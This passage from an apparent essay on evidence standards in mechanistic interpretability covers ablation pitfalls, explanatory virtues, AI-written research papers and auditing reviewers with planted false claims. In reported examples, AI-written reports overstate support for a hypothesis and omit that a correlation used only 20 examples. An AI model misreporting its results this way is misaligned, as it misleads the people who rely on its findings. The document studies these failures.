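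It is better if someone other than the authors proposes the rival account, because authors can choose a weak one. Both accounts may also be false. Readers of two-sided explanations also rejected more correct answers, so reviewers who see a rival account may reject more true claims.

A reviewer can test a claim about a network by removing or changing a component and checking whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This can reveal what an explanation leaves out, much as questions about race seemed to expose the biased bail model.

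Removing a component can give a misleading measure of its effect because the rest of the network reacts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later components can partly compensate for a missing one. If a component normally adds 10 points to a word's score and later components make up 7 of them, removing it lowers the score by only 3. Removal can also overstate a component's role, and Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a song region in the bird's brain stops normal singing, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers, which suggests that the sudden change had disrupted other regions.

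Even an accurately measured effect does not show what a component does. Removing either the battery or the fuel pump stops a car from starting, but the two parts do different jobs. Joshi and colleagues add that if changing some activations makes a model refuse, researchers have found a way to control refusal on the tested prompts. Other components might have the same effect, and the control might fail against a new kind of attack.

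Finally, a reviewer can judge the results before reading the discussion. Estimating apartment prices before seeing the model seemed to protect people from being distracted by its formula. A reviewer could similarly read the question and the method, write down what result would support the claim, and then look at the numbers. One AI-written report that Bai and colleagues checked said its evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis, although the circuit it had identified scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. A reviewer who saw that score first would be hard to convince that the evidence supported the hypothesis.

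This order of reading does not help if the number is wrong. Another AI-written report included a correlation of 0.66 but omitted that it came from only the first 20 examples. On all the data, the correlation was 0.72. The evaluator found this by running the code, while the human expert missed it. A reviewer also cannot see the experiments that the authors left out.

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these requests improves reviewers' judgement. The requests also take work, and the findings on how effort affects checking suggest that reviewers will skip them unless the authors supply most of the results.

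### Proposed standards of evidence

Researchers have proposed several general standards, and they disagree about what a good one looks like. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation must be causal and falsifiable. Beyond that, they give most weight to simplicity, to success on data that nobody had when they wrote the explanation, and to being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit would raise

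$$\log(\text{Acc}(E)) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Suppose a neuron responds to a sentence to which the explanation gave a probability of only 1 in 8. An exception that predicts this response with certainty gains 3 bits of accuracy. If it takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 7, and the exception is a mere patch. If the same 10 bits account for ten such sentences, the score rises by 20, and the original explanation was missing something real.

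Some researchers see promise in compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee with less computation. This test doesn't depend on the reader's impression, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

Hu and colleagues draw on neuroscience, where researchers once took the selective response of single neurons as an explanation of how the brain recognises objects. They start from the principle that every finding depends on how researchers measured it. They then ask:

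- whether the neuron, feature or circuit is the right thing to study;
- whether the model uses the information found there;
- what role the component plays;
- how the roles fit together;
- what stays the same under other conditions.

After answering the last question, researchers may need to return to the first, so Hu and colleagues do not want the principles treated as a "static checklist". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) does propose a checklist for claims that a small circuit performs a task. Its tool uses a language model to look for evidence on each item in the written explanation. Reviewers can apply a checklist consistently and see at once what is missing. But this tool checks only what the explanation contains, so a false explanation could pass if it mentions the right tests.

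Researchers also disagree about whether a model has one true explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model's internal computations determine a unique ideal explanation. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence can at best narrow the possibilities to a group of explanations that fit equally well. Both could be right if a unique explanation exists but the available tests cannot find it. The second view is more useful to a reviewer because it suggests accepting only what all the fitting explanations have in common. That may not be much, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports 85 perfect circuits for one small network.

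Others would judge interpretability by practical results. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed measuring progress on well-chosen proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy carries over only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. The dispute matters less once the claim is clear. Running certain tests can show that a tool catches bad outputs in those tests, but a claim about how the model works needs more evidence.

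Most of the researchers behind these proposals would accept that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions that connect their evidence to a causal claim.

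### Research written by AI

AI agents can now produce whole papers for reviewers to judge. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors gave one of the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The lower-scoring paper claimed that no signal from inside a model would help detect changes in the model's input data. The agent, which had to design a detector to warn of such changes, had tried a few of these signals without success. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, called this reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The obvious alternative explanation for the failures is that the agent had not tried the right signals.

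These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, an advantage few reviewers have. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to defend. The experiment is weak evidence on whether fluent writing misleads reviewers, because both complained that the papers were hard to follow.

The agents also had AI reviewers check their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, though one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

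### Auditing reviewers with planted claims

To find out whether reviewers can tell true claims from false ones, an auditor has to give them both. Suppose an auditor mixes 20 true interpretability claims with 20 planted false ones, and the reviewers decide as follows:

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 18 | 12 |
| Rejected | 2 | 8 |

The reviewers accepted 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. If a claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, approval raises that to

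$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.60} = 60\%$$

Rejection is more informative than acceptance. Only 2 of the 10 rejected claims were true, so a rejection lowers the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 20%. These reviewers are more useful for identifying doubtful claims than for confirming true ones.

The chance that an approved claim is true also depends on the share of submitted claims that are true. With the same reviewers, that chance is 86% if 80% of submissions are true, but only 27% if 20% are. A second approval helps if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. A true claim would then be 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely as a false one to get both approvals, which would raise a 50% chance to 69%. If both reviewers overlook the same missing control, the second approval adds little evidence.

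Forty claims are too few for a precise answer. An approximate 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 1.02 to 2.21, so approval might barely change a 50% chance that a claim is true, or might raise it to 69%. An exact test of whether the reviewers accepted true claims more often than false ones gives p = .065. With 200 true and 200 false claims and the same acceptance rates, the interval would narrow to 1.33 to 1.70. As in the crowd experiments, having more people judge the same claims would not narrow it this way.

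The auditor may also be wrong about which claims are true. The "previous-token head" claim came from published work, and an auditor could easily have used it as a true claim. Suppose that 4 of the 20 "true" claims are actually false and that reviewers accept them at the same 60% rate as the planted ones. Reviewers must then have accepted 97.5% of the 16 true claims, so the correct ratio is about 1.6 and the audit makes them look worse than they are. An auditor could avoid this problem by building small networks with known mechanisms, but claims about those may be much easier to check than claims about a large language model.

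Planted falsehoods may also be unlike real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, which people also found hardest to notice in chains of moral reasoning. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The detection rates also cannot give a likelihood ratio, because Litvak did not measure false alarms.

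The choice of papers also affects how systems compare. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers. One system found significantly more of the errors than another in astrophysics (70.6% against 61.3%) but slightly fewer in machine learning (76.7% against 81.1%, not a significant difference).

AI reviewers may recognise a well-known circuit from their training data, as Claude did, and so pass an audit on claims they have memorised. Human reviewers may notice that a planted sentence doesn't fit the rest of the paper. If they know that half the claims are false, they will probably also read more suspiciously than usual. An auditor could avoid this extra suspicion by mixing a few planted claims into ordinary submissions, but collecting enough of them would take much longer.
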